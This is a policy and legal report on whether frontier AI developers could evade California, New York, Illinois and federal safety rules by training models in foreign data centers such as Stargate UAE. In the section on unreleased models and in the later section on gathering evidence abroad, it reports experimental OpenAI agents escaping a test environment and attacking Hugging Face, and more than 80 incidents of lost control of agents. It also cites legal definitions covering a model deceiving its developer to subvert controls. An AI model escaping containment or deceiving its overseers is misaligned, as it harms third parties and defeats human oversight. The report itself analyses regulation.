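# Whether developers would train frontier AI models abroad to avoid domestic safety rules

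## What counts as training abroad to avoid safety rules?

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few companies can build them. Since 2024, the European Union and several US states, including California and New York, have adopted laws that require those companies to take safety measures, such as publishing a plan for handling severe risks. Over the same period, AI developers and their partners have started building very large data centers outside the United States, partly because power is easier to get there. A developer that trains its models there may also escape some of the rules at home, depending on how each law is worded.

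### What a training run needs

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, usually on thousands of specialized chips over weeks or months. An explainer from the AI news site Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, describes how the chips work through a batch of data, adjust the model slightly to fit that batch better, share the adjustment with one another and go on to the next batch. The chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. When the run ends, the weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model in any country.

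Lawmakers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and duties apply above a set number, called a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the US state laws and 10^25 in the EU. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is five times the US threshold and fifty times the EU's. It was the largest run then known. The count is a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), and it spares smaller developers the burden of regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) noted that only a few companies could manage a frontier run, and only once or twice a year. More models will exceed the thresholds if they stay where they are. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models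 over 10^26 operations by 2030.

Besides chips, a training run needs people, data and electricity, and enough electricity is hard to find in one place. Epoch AI reported that the largest runs drew more than 100 megawatts and many lasted over 100 days. It forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The biggest data center on its list, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion.

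A training site can be far from both the developer's researchers and the model's eventual users. Researchers can start, monitor and correct a run remotely, so only the staff who maintain the machines need to be on site. The training data can also be sent by cable, though *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on training across several sites, notes that the volumes are massive. Users' location matters mainly once the model is finished, because a nearby data center can answer their questions faster. Training runs are "far less location-dependent", according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

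OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The developer, the owner of the chips and the data center can therefore each fall under a different legal system.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it, without changing its substance. The term came from debates on offshore finance. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what it covers, and some writers use it for any kind of legal avoidance. That definition would include almost every decision to build abroad, so a narrower one is more useful.

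*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) collects the main definitions of regulatory arbitrage. Frank Partnoy wrote of transactions "designed specifically" to gain from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer gives the example of a company that would minimize its management problems by incorporating in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. The business is the same in both places, and only its legal treatment differs. For Annelise Riles, the distinguishing feature of arbitrage is that "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice".

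One of Pollman's technology cases comes close to that ideal. Shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. Weaker privacy law could then apply without any change to the service. Data center cases are less clear-cut because Abu Dhabi differs from California in its laws, power supply, investors and exposure to missile attack, and a firm that builds there may be after any of the advantages.

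A hypothetical firm might have its headquarters in San Francisco, its training cluster in Abu Dhabi and customers worldwide. A similar real project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented as the largest such deployment outside the United States. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and the Emirati authorities were considering spreading the later phases over several sites. Oracle's chairman has described the cluster as a way to connect Emirati agencies and businesses to advanced models, so unlike the hypothetical firm's cluster, it may be used more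 for serving users than for training.

If a firm chose Abu Dhabi because it could get power there sooner, and every safety rule that bound it before still does, it has made an ordinary decision about a site. If a law at home covers only training runs on home soil, the firm has also shed a legal duty, much as someone who moves for a job may end up paying less tax. The public loses the same protection as it would if the firm had moved to avoid the law, but Partnoy's phrase "designed specifically" does not fit. The move is arbitrage in the strict sense only if the rule changed the decision, meaning that the firm would have built somewhere else under equal rules.

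In all of these cases, outsiders see a firm building a data center abroad and citing electricity as the reason. The statutes are enough to tell whether a rule stopped applying, but the motive is harder to establish, because a firm that left to escape a rule would still have every reason to give that explanation. The motive matters when choosing a remedy. If the firm escaped the duty by accident, a legislature can widen the law and the cluster will probably stay where it is. A firm that left because of the duty may respond to a wider law by moving something else.

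### The four connecting factors

What else it could usefully move depends on the connecting factor in each law, meaning the fact that brings a person or an act under it. Four of them matter for frontier training:

- Place of training. A state can regulate what happens on its territory. A data center abroad operates under local law, and the host government may be able to compel the company to disclose data or alter its operations, as Brookings notes.
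- Identity of the developer. A state can bind companies that have their seat there, wherever they act. It can do the same with the company that rents out the machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) observed that most cloud providers are in the United States and that US companies are subject to US regulations.
- Place of sale or use. A state can set conditions for any model that people use on its territory, whoever trained it.
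- Origin of the chips. A state whose companies supply the chips can attach conditions to their export.

For the San Francisco firm, with the United States as home, they change as follows.

| Connecting factor | Only the cluster moves | The company moves too | It also gives up the home market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Abroad | Abroad | Abroad |
| Identity of the developer | US | Foreign | Foreign |
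| Place of sale or use | US and abroad | US and abroad | Abroad only |
| Origin of the chips | US | US | US |

Moving the cluster abroad avoids only the rules that depend on where training takes place. To avoid rules that apply to American companies, the firm itself would have to move, and what counts as moving is debatable. If it set up a new parent company in Abu Dhabi but kept its researchers in San Francisco, California would still have people and offices to regulate. Rules on sale or use would apply until the firm stopped serving American customers, which is a far greater sacrifice than changing where it is based.

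The last row stays the same as long as the firm uses American chips. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other US technology. These terms concern rivalry and investment and place no safety duty on developers, but they show that a country that supplies the hardware can bargain for conditions in a country it does not govern.

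Pollman asks why companies do not practice more arbitrage when there are so many differences between laws to exploit. Part of her answer is that a company can seldom choose one law by itself, because each law comes bundled with other laws, the workforce, the investors and the executives' personal preferences. The firm that moves only its cluster takes on a small part of the Emirati bundle. The firm that also moves its seat has to persuade its researchers to come along or manage them from abroad.

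### A run split across several countries

The table gives each run a single location, but some runs are now spread across several. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, where one company coordinates several distant data centers, from decentralized training, where many contributors pool their machines and nobody is in charge. They list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as distributed runs, though the companies have not published how far apart the data centers were.

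The simplest method is data parallelism, in which every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch. The sites then exchange and combine their results and apply the same update to every copy. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI analyzed a ten-gigawatt run split over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each batch would need about five seconds of computing and at most a quarter of a second of synchronizing. The split would add no more than five days to a 100-day run and less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus where possible, because a single site is simpler to run.

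Splitting a training run across an ocean is harder. The links in Epoch AI's design carry 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Kryś and colleagues write that newer methods reduce the traffic, often by as much as a factor of 500. A 500-fold reduction would in theory lower the requirement to about 12 terabits per second, well within MAREA's capacity. But the models that startups had trained across continents by mid-2025 had around 10 billion parameters (individual weights), far fewer than frontier models.

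Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves through practice attempts, is easier to split between data centers. *TensorHub* (2026) tested an arrangement in which chips in one data center updated the weights while chips in another generated the attempts. Without the paper's software, each chip in the second center waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. With it, the first pair of chips waited 2.5 seconds for the transfer between centers, and the others copied the weights locally in under half a second.

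Suppose the San Francisco firm updates the weights in California but generates the attempts in Abu Dhabi. Most of the operations could then take place in the Emirates. It is unclear whether a law on training "in" a state would cover this run unless the law specifies whether what counts is the share of operations, the site of the update, or any contribution at all. The definition of arbitrage needs a small change to cover split runs. A split run avoids a rule to the extent that the foreign part takes it outside a law that would have covered the whole run at home, and it is arbitrage if the firm split the run for that reason.

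The other connecting factors don't change, since one company still coordinates the run, sells the model and obtains the chips. That company is also not hard to find. Transformer cites research finding that only around a dozen companies own data centers able to supply the computing for a frontier model, even across multiple locations. Decentralised training might leave no developer to identify, but it is still far from producing frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that plain data parallelism over ordinary home connections would need 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek v3, and the methods that get around this limit have so far produced much smaller models.

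### The offshoring argument

The fear that computing will move to countries with lenient rules predates AI laws. Froomkin (1996), in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, expected offshore data havens to weaken European data protection, though he thought the threat to income tax was vastly overstated. Nussbaum (2023), in the Lawfare essay *Offshore*, argued that if countries begin to regulate AI effectively, companies will escape the rules through the kind of structures now used to hide money.

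Nussbaum gives the example of a firm that wants to sell election disinformation to a political party in a neighboring country, which the law at home may forbid. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with little privacy protection, leases a data center in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum also points to shipowners who register their vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety requirements. He reasons that this should be even easier with software than with massive ships that anyone can track.

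The argument assumes that rules apply based on where the computing happens and which company does it, since those are what the firm in the story changes. It is a good argument against rules of that type, but it gives little weight to where the model is used and none to where the chips come from. The essay itself mentions that OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions. Italy had power over OpenAI because people there used the product, regardless of where it was trained.

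Nussbaum concedes that the most effective systems belong to large firms with much to lose, and his forecast depends on models becoming smaller and cheaper. That may well describe the disinformation trade, but the largest training runs have become bigger and more expensive, moving toward sites that draw as much power as a city. Such a site is even easier to track than a ship and, unlike a ship, cannot relocate when the rules change.

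Later versions of the argument do concern large developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warned that they might relocate, or just send their workloads, to countries with lower standards, and called for research on how far businesses would go to avoid oversight. OpenAI has also warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case against safety rules.

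Nussbaum's story leaves out the government's response. In Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's model of the contest between governments and AI companies, a government can respond after a company evades a rule. It can tolerate the evasion, as governments without the skills or the political will often do, or it can extend the law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that still refuses to comply can then withdraw from the market. If American legislators extended the law this way, the San Francisco firm would still have its cluster in Abu Dhabi, but it would have to choose between complying with the rule and losing its American customers.

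## Do state laws in California, New York and Illinois follow a developer abroad?

California, New York and Illinois have laws written for frontier developers, and a San Francisco company that trained its models in Abu Dhabi would still have to meet nearly all of their requirements. The laws mostly apply to the developer and its models, so the location of the chips rarely matters. They are weaker for models that a company keeps for its own use, and for companies with no base in the state.

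California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. That law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

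### Who the laws cover

SB 53 regulates any "frontier developer", defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not mention where training takes place or require the developer to have an office or customers in California. The word "initiated" matters for developers that use rented chips. If researchers in San Francisco start a run on an Emirati company's machines, they have initiated it, even if someone argues that the machines' owner did the training.

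New York defines a developer in the same way but adds a territorial limit. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the duties apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Training is part of developing a model, so the place of training matters, but a model trained in Abu Dhabi is still covered if the company offers it to New Yorkers or if staff in a New York office helped to build it.

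Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model". Its main duties have no territorial limit, but one section requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a model "in whole or in part in this State". Lawyers for Illinois could argue that because legislators wrote a territorial limit into that section, they left it out of the others on purpose. A developer's lawyers could answer that courts normally read a state law as applying only within the state unless it clearly goes further.

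All three laws count the computing used for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and none excludes computing done abroad. If the San Francisco firm updates its weights in California and generates the practice attempts in Abu Dhabi, the computing in both places counts toward the threshold.

According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the text of the three states' laws covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. None of the laws contains that test. It is a fair inference for New York, because the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a company that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers does that partly in New York. The California and Illinois definitions are broader and, read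 literally, include a developer with no users in either state. Courts are unlikely to apply them that broadly and might well limit them to developers with local users. Crowell is therefore probably right about companies that sell across the United States, but its test doesn't settle whether the laws cover a model that has no users outside the company.

### Duties, deadlines and penalties

New York and Illinois borrowed most of their wording from California, so the differences lie mainly in deadlines, penalties and the Illinois audit.

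| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $500 million a year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Transparency report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
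| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another schedule | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit (large developers) | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement (large developers) | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
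| Does place of training matter? | No | Yes, as one of three alternatives | Only for the disclosure statement |

All three states require a developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in the table, and only large developers are liable for them. A company that fails to file a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois also faces a charge of $1,000 a day.

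### What changes for the San Francisco firm

A large firm that trained its next model entirely in Abu Dhabi and sold it worldwide would still have to publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework would have to cover the security of unreleased weights, including those stored in the Emirati data center, and the firm would have to follow it there too.

However, the firm writes the framework itself. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The San Francisco firm could therefore write looser procedures for its foreign site. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but California could not reject the new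 version. The firm could do the same for a site in California, so it would gain nothing by moving.

The transparency report is due when the firm releases the model, regardless of where the training took place. The report must give the release date, the languages, the intended uses and, for a large developer, summaries of the risk assessments, but it need not give the place of training. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois must list the company's main address and its offices in the state, but need not list its data centers. A regulator could therefore receive every required document without learning that a model was trained in Abu Dhabi.

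The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on what the developer knows. California gives it 15 days from discovering an incident, and Illinois gives it 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If thieves copied the weights and the Emirati operator didn't tell the developer, neither period would start. A contract obliging the operator to report breaches at once would solve most of this problem, but the laws don't require one.

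California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also still applies. If the firm publicly claims that its Abu Dhabi cluster has safeguards it lacks, it breaks California law just as it would if the cluster were in California.

A company might try to avoid these laws by giving the work to an Emirati subsidiary. All three laws count the revenue of affiliates, so the subsidiary would be a large developer from its first day even if it earned nothing. The parent would also remain a developer if its staff initiated the training run. It would fall outside the definition only if the subsidiary planned and started the training with its own staff. The states would then have to bring a foreign company into their courts, which is harder.

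### Models that are never released

Developers use some of their most capable models internally for months before release, and they may never release others. This is called internal deployment, although the state laws call it "internal use" and reserve "deploy" for giving a model to outsiders. An unreleased model needs no transparency report, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment.

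Other duties do cover internal use. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of such risk. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries for the state, according to the California Legislature (2025) bill analysis.

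Under California's SB 53, the San Francisco firm would have to report on the risks of a model that it trained in Abu Dhabi and never released, if it used the model internally and assessed those risks. It would not have to announce that the model exists or that a training run has begun. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. But the company must also follow its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses internal use, and this makes it harder to avoid reporting by not assessing. SB 53 does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether testing an experimental model counts.

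The text of Illinois's law imposes the same duty. New York's duty applies only if the firm developed or operated the model at least partly in New York, and the act does not define "operating". If the researchers are in San Francisco and the chips are in Abu Dhabi, New York's law probably does not apply. If a team in Manhattan uses the model every day to write code, the state could argue that the model operates partly there.

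The duty to report incidents extends to unreleased models, and the reporting forms must cover whether internal use was involved. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage.

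In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even a serious attack like this, with no deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a billion dollars, would probably be reportable only under that definition's deception clause.

California nevertheless sued OpenAI over it on November 16, under much older and more general laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's public nuisance provision on its first page. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every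 major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the court accepts the state's theory, companies that experiment with unreleased models will face duties in California well beyond those in SB 53. Whether those duties would extend to experiments on a foreign cluster depends partly on how California courts read the Unfair Competition Law.

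### How far a state may regulate conduct elsewhere

A court would first ask whether the legislature meant the law to apply outside the state, before reaching any constitutional question. California courts presume that a state law does not govern events outside California unless the legislature clearly intended it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to unpaid overtime that non-residents had worked in other states, even though Oracle was headquartered in California and had set its pay policy there. Illinois has a similar rule. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), its supreme court limited the state's consumer fraud law to transactions that take place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

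The presumption against applying state law outside the state should not stop California from enforcing most of SB 53. A San Francisco company that fails to publish a framework or send a summary commits the violation at its headquarters. The duty to comply with the framework is harder to enforce, because the violation may concern what technicians did in Abu Dhabi, and Oracle's overtime case suggests that a decision at headquarters is not always enough for California law to apply. Illinois is in a weaker position because, if the firm has only customers there, little about an unreleased model takes place in the state beyond the failure to send a report to its emergency management agency.

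The constitutional argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on the states that courts infer from Congress's power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Even where Congress has passed no law, a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden their trade excessively. Businesses used to argue that a state law was also invalid if its practical effect was to control conduct in other states.

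The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very tight confinement. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban in effect regulated how farmers elsewhere housed their pigs. All nine justices declined to strike down the law merely because of such effects, and five voted to dismiss the pork producers' case. Six justices, however, would still let courts weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

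The states can make a good case under this decision. Their laws treat local and outside developers alike, and the burden is mostly writing, publishing and reporting. Crowell advises clients that the three laws are similar enough for one compliance program, and notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. A company facing a 15-day deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another can meet both by reporting within 72 hours.

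A challenger would point out that the pork law applied only to sales in California, whereas SB 53 applies whether or not the developer sells anything there. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the federal appeals court for California considered a state law that required sellers to pay artists a royalty on resales. The court struck down the law as it applied to sales in other states, even though the sellers lived in California. That decision predates the pork case, and how much of it survives is debatable. SB 53 also requires a company to disclose what it does, while the art law required a payment on an out-of-state sale. The challenge would be strongest from a developer with no staff or customers in California, which SB 53's text still covers. New York's scope clause avoids this problem, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE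 Act)* suggests that the narrower scope may help the state against legal challenges.

States have less freedom to regulate a cluster in Abu Dhabi if their laws interfere with federal foreign policy. California once required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. Like a state AI disclosure law applied to a foreign cluster, it required companies to disclose events abroad. A developer could try the same argument if the US and UAE governments agreed on how to oversee the cluster, but it would have to show a real conflict between the state law and that agreement.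 An agreement about chips and investment would probably not be enough. This argument is separate from federal efforts to displace state AI laws altogether.

### Which courts could hear the case

A state's courts also need personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. Under *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), a company can be sued on any matter in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. California courts could therefore hear a case against the San Francisco firm about anything it did in Abu Dhabi.

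Elsewhere the claim has to arise from, or relate to, the company's dealings with the state. The Supreme Court read this requirement broadly in *Ford v. Montana* (2021). It let a state's courts hear a claim about a car Ford had first sold in another state, because Ford marketed the same model in the state where the suit was brought. New York and Illinois could apply that reasoning to a chatbot the firm sells to their residents. The reasoning works less well for an unreleased model. The firm would say that its subscriptions in Chicago have nothing to do with a system nobody in Chicago can use. The states would have to answer that the sales and the missing report concern the same line of business.

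Moving the company's headquarters abroad would weaken California's position only if the company were actually run from there. In *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), a case about federal court jurisdiction, the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its officers direct and coordinate its activities. If a new parent company in Abu Dhabi took instructions from executives in San Francisco, California could argue that the business had never left. If the executives left too, California would have to rely on the firm's remaining staff and sales in the state, and each would support only claims connected with it.

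### Gathering evidence abroad

State investigators depend on what they can demand from the company, because none of the three laws lets officials inspect a data center at home, and a state attorney general has no authority to search one in Abu Dhabi. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint filed in November, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The state could have asked OpenAI the same questions if the tests had run on chips in the Emirates.

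A state can often obtain documents from abroad. The Supreme Court held in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) that American courts may order a party before them to produce evidence located in another country without first using the treaty procedure for such requests. Researchers who run a cluster remotely also leave messages, code and monitoring records at headquarters. The cluster operator's records, such as logs of who entered the building or handled the machines, are harder to get. If the cluster is in the UAE and its operator has no presence in the United States, the state would have to ask the Emirati courts for help, and they could take a long time to respond or refuse.

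The host country's law may forbid the firm to hand over some records. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It does not allow redactions to comply with a foreign secrecy order. The firm might therefore have to break one country's law to obey the other's, although it could often describe the same information as a trade secret or a security risk. The firm must keep the unredacted version for five years.

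From 2028 Illinois will also have a yearly audit to draw on. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. An auditor hired by the company could visit the Abu Dhabi site with the operator's consent, while an Illinois official would need the host government's consent. But the audit covers compliance with the company's own framework and related duties, so its value abroad depends on how thoroughly that framework covers the foreign site.

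Employees can also tell the state what documents leave out. California and Illinois protect staff who report serious dangers or violations if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of those people would probably still work in San Francisco. The protection covers only the developer's own employees, so it would exclude most of the technicians in Abu Dhabi, who would work for the data center's operator.

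## Do federal US laws and reporting duties cover training abroad?

No general federal rule requires frontier developers to report their training runs or meet safety standards, whether they train at home or abroad. The government began developing one in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. Several bills in Congress would create new duties. The most detailed would probably cover most of what an American company trains abroad, although its wording is open to dispute.

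### The reporting duty that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing very powerful models or holding very large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the department's export controls, sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

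The rule would have required a company to notify BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to acquiring a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Running at its maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. BIS would then have sent the company questions about the security of the training process, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

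The executive order also required companies to report the location and computing power of each large cluster, which none of the three state laws requires.

Compliance would have taken little staff time. BIS expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. Split equally, that is about two months of one employee's time per company. No company would move a multibillion-dollar cluster to save that, though some might have minded disclosing their test results and security arrangements more.

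The rule applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organized under American law, "including foreign branches". It applied wherever the training took place, so the San Francisco firm would have had to report a run in Abu Dhabi just as it would one in California.

Unlike a branch, a foreign subsidiary is a separate company, usually formed under the law of the host country. The definition did not mention foreign subsidiaries, and an Emirati one is not organized under American law. If the subsidiary had planned and carried out the run with its own staff, its parent could have argued that neither company owed BIS a report. That argument would have been much weaker if researchers in San Francisco had started the run, because the parent would then have been conducting it. Read literally, the rule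 also covered any American engineer who conducted the run for the subsidiary, but BIS was plainly thinking of large technology companies.

The duty to report large computing clusters had a similar limit. The Emirati company G42 would not have had to report Stargate UAE, but an American partner that acquired a large enough cluster there would have.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before BIS issued a final rule. A later president could revive the reporting duty without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant parts of the Defense Production Act.

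### What is in force now

The federal arrangements that replaced it are voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, set up a framework in which developers can work with federal agencies on national security assessments. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the order ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Developers can choose whether to submit a model, regardless of where they trained it.

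Developers also have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models for security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the office was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the office access to major new models before and after their release. Companies can provide this access over the internet, so where a model was trained makes little practical difference. But testing a nearly finished model reveals little about how well a company guarded the weights in a foreign data center during training.

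In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). For now the center depends on the administration's support and the developers' cooperation.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, targets state AI laws. It directs the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to list those it considers onerous, and White House officials to draft legislation that would displace many of them. The order places no duty on developers and cannot cancel a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. If the task force won a case against California's SB 53, the San Francisco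 firm would be free of that law at home too and would have one less reason to leave.

The US government has binding powers over exports, which it used in June 2026 to require licenses for some of Anthropic's models. These powers restrict who may receive a model or a chip, but they are not a general safety law for developers.

### The bills in Congress

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Of these, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the most developed rules for frontier training. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. The bill was referred to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan lists no later action (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

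The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. As in California, the definition doesn't depend on where the model is trained or on the company's nationality. But the company must do business across state or national borders, and the model must be "made available or used" in such business.

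The duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report on the risks of internal use.
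- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

The bill covers a foreign cluster better than the state laws do in two ways. Any theft of weights is a reportable incident, while the state laws count a theft only if it leads to death or injury. If someone copied the weights in Abu Dhabi, the San Francisco firm would have to tell the Commerce Department once it found out. The licensed organization also has a right to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, with no exception for those abroad, and it must report at least every six months. But the bill does not bring back the duty to report where clusters are. A large developer must register its main address and American offices, but not its data centers.

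The bill also lets the secretary of commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows of it and helps continue the prohibited work, which could include the operator of an Emirati data center. An operator with no American assets might ignore the order, but the developer could not easily do so, because each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day and willful violators could go to prison. Because researchers control a training run remotely, the training would normally stop if the San Francisco firm obeyed the order.

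The bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled that way. Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend that, and Congress could correct it in a few words, but under the current text a directly owned Emirati subsidiary could argue that it is not an affiliate.

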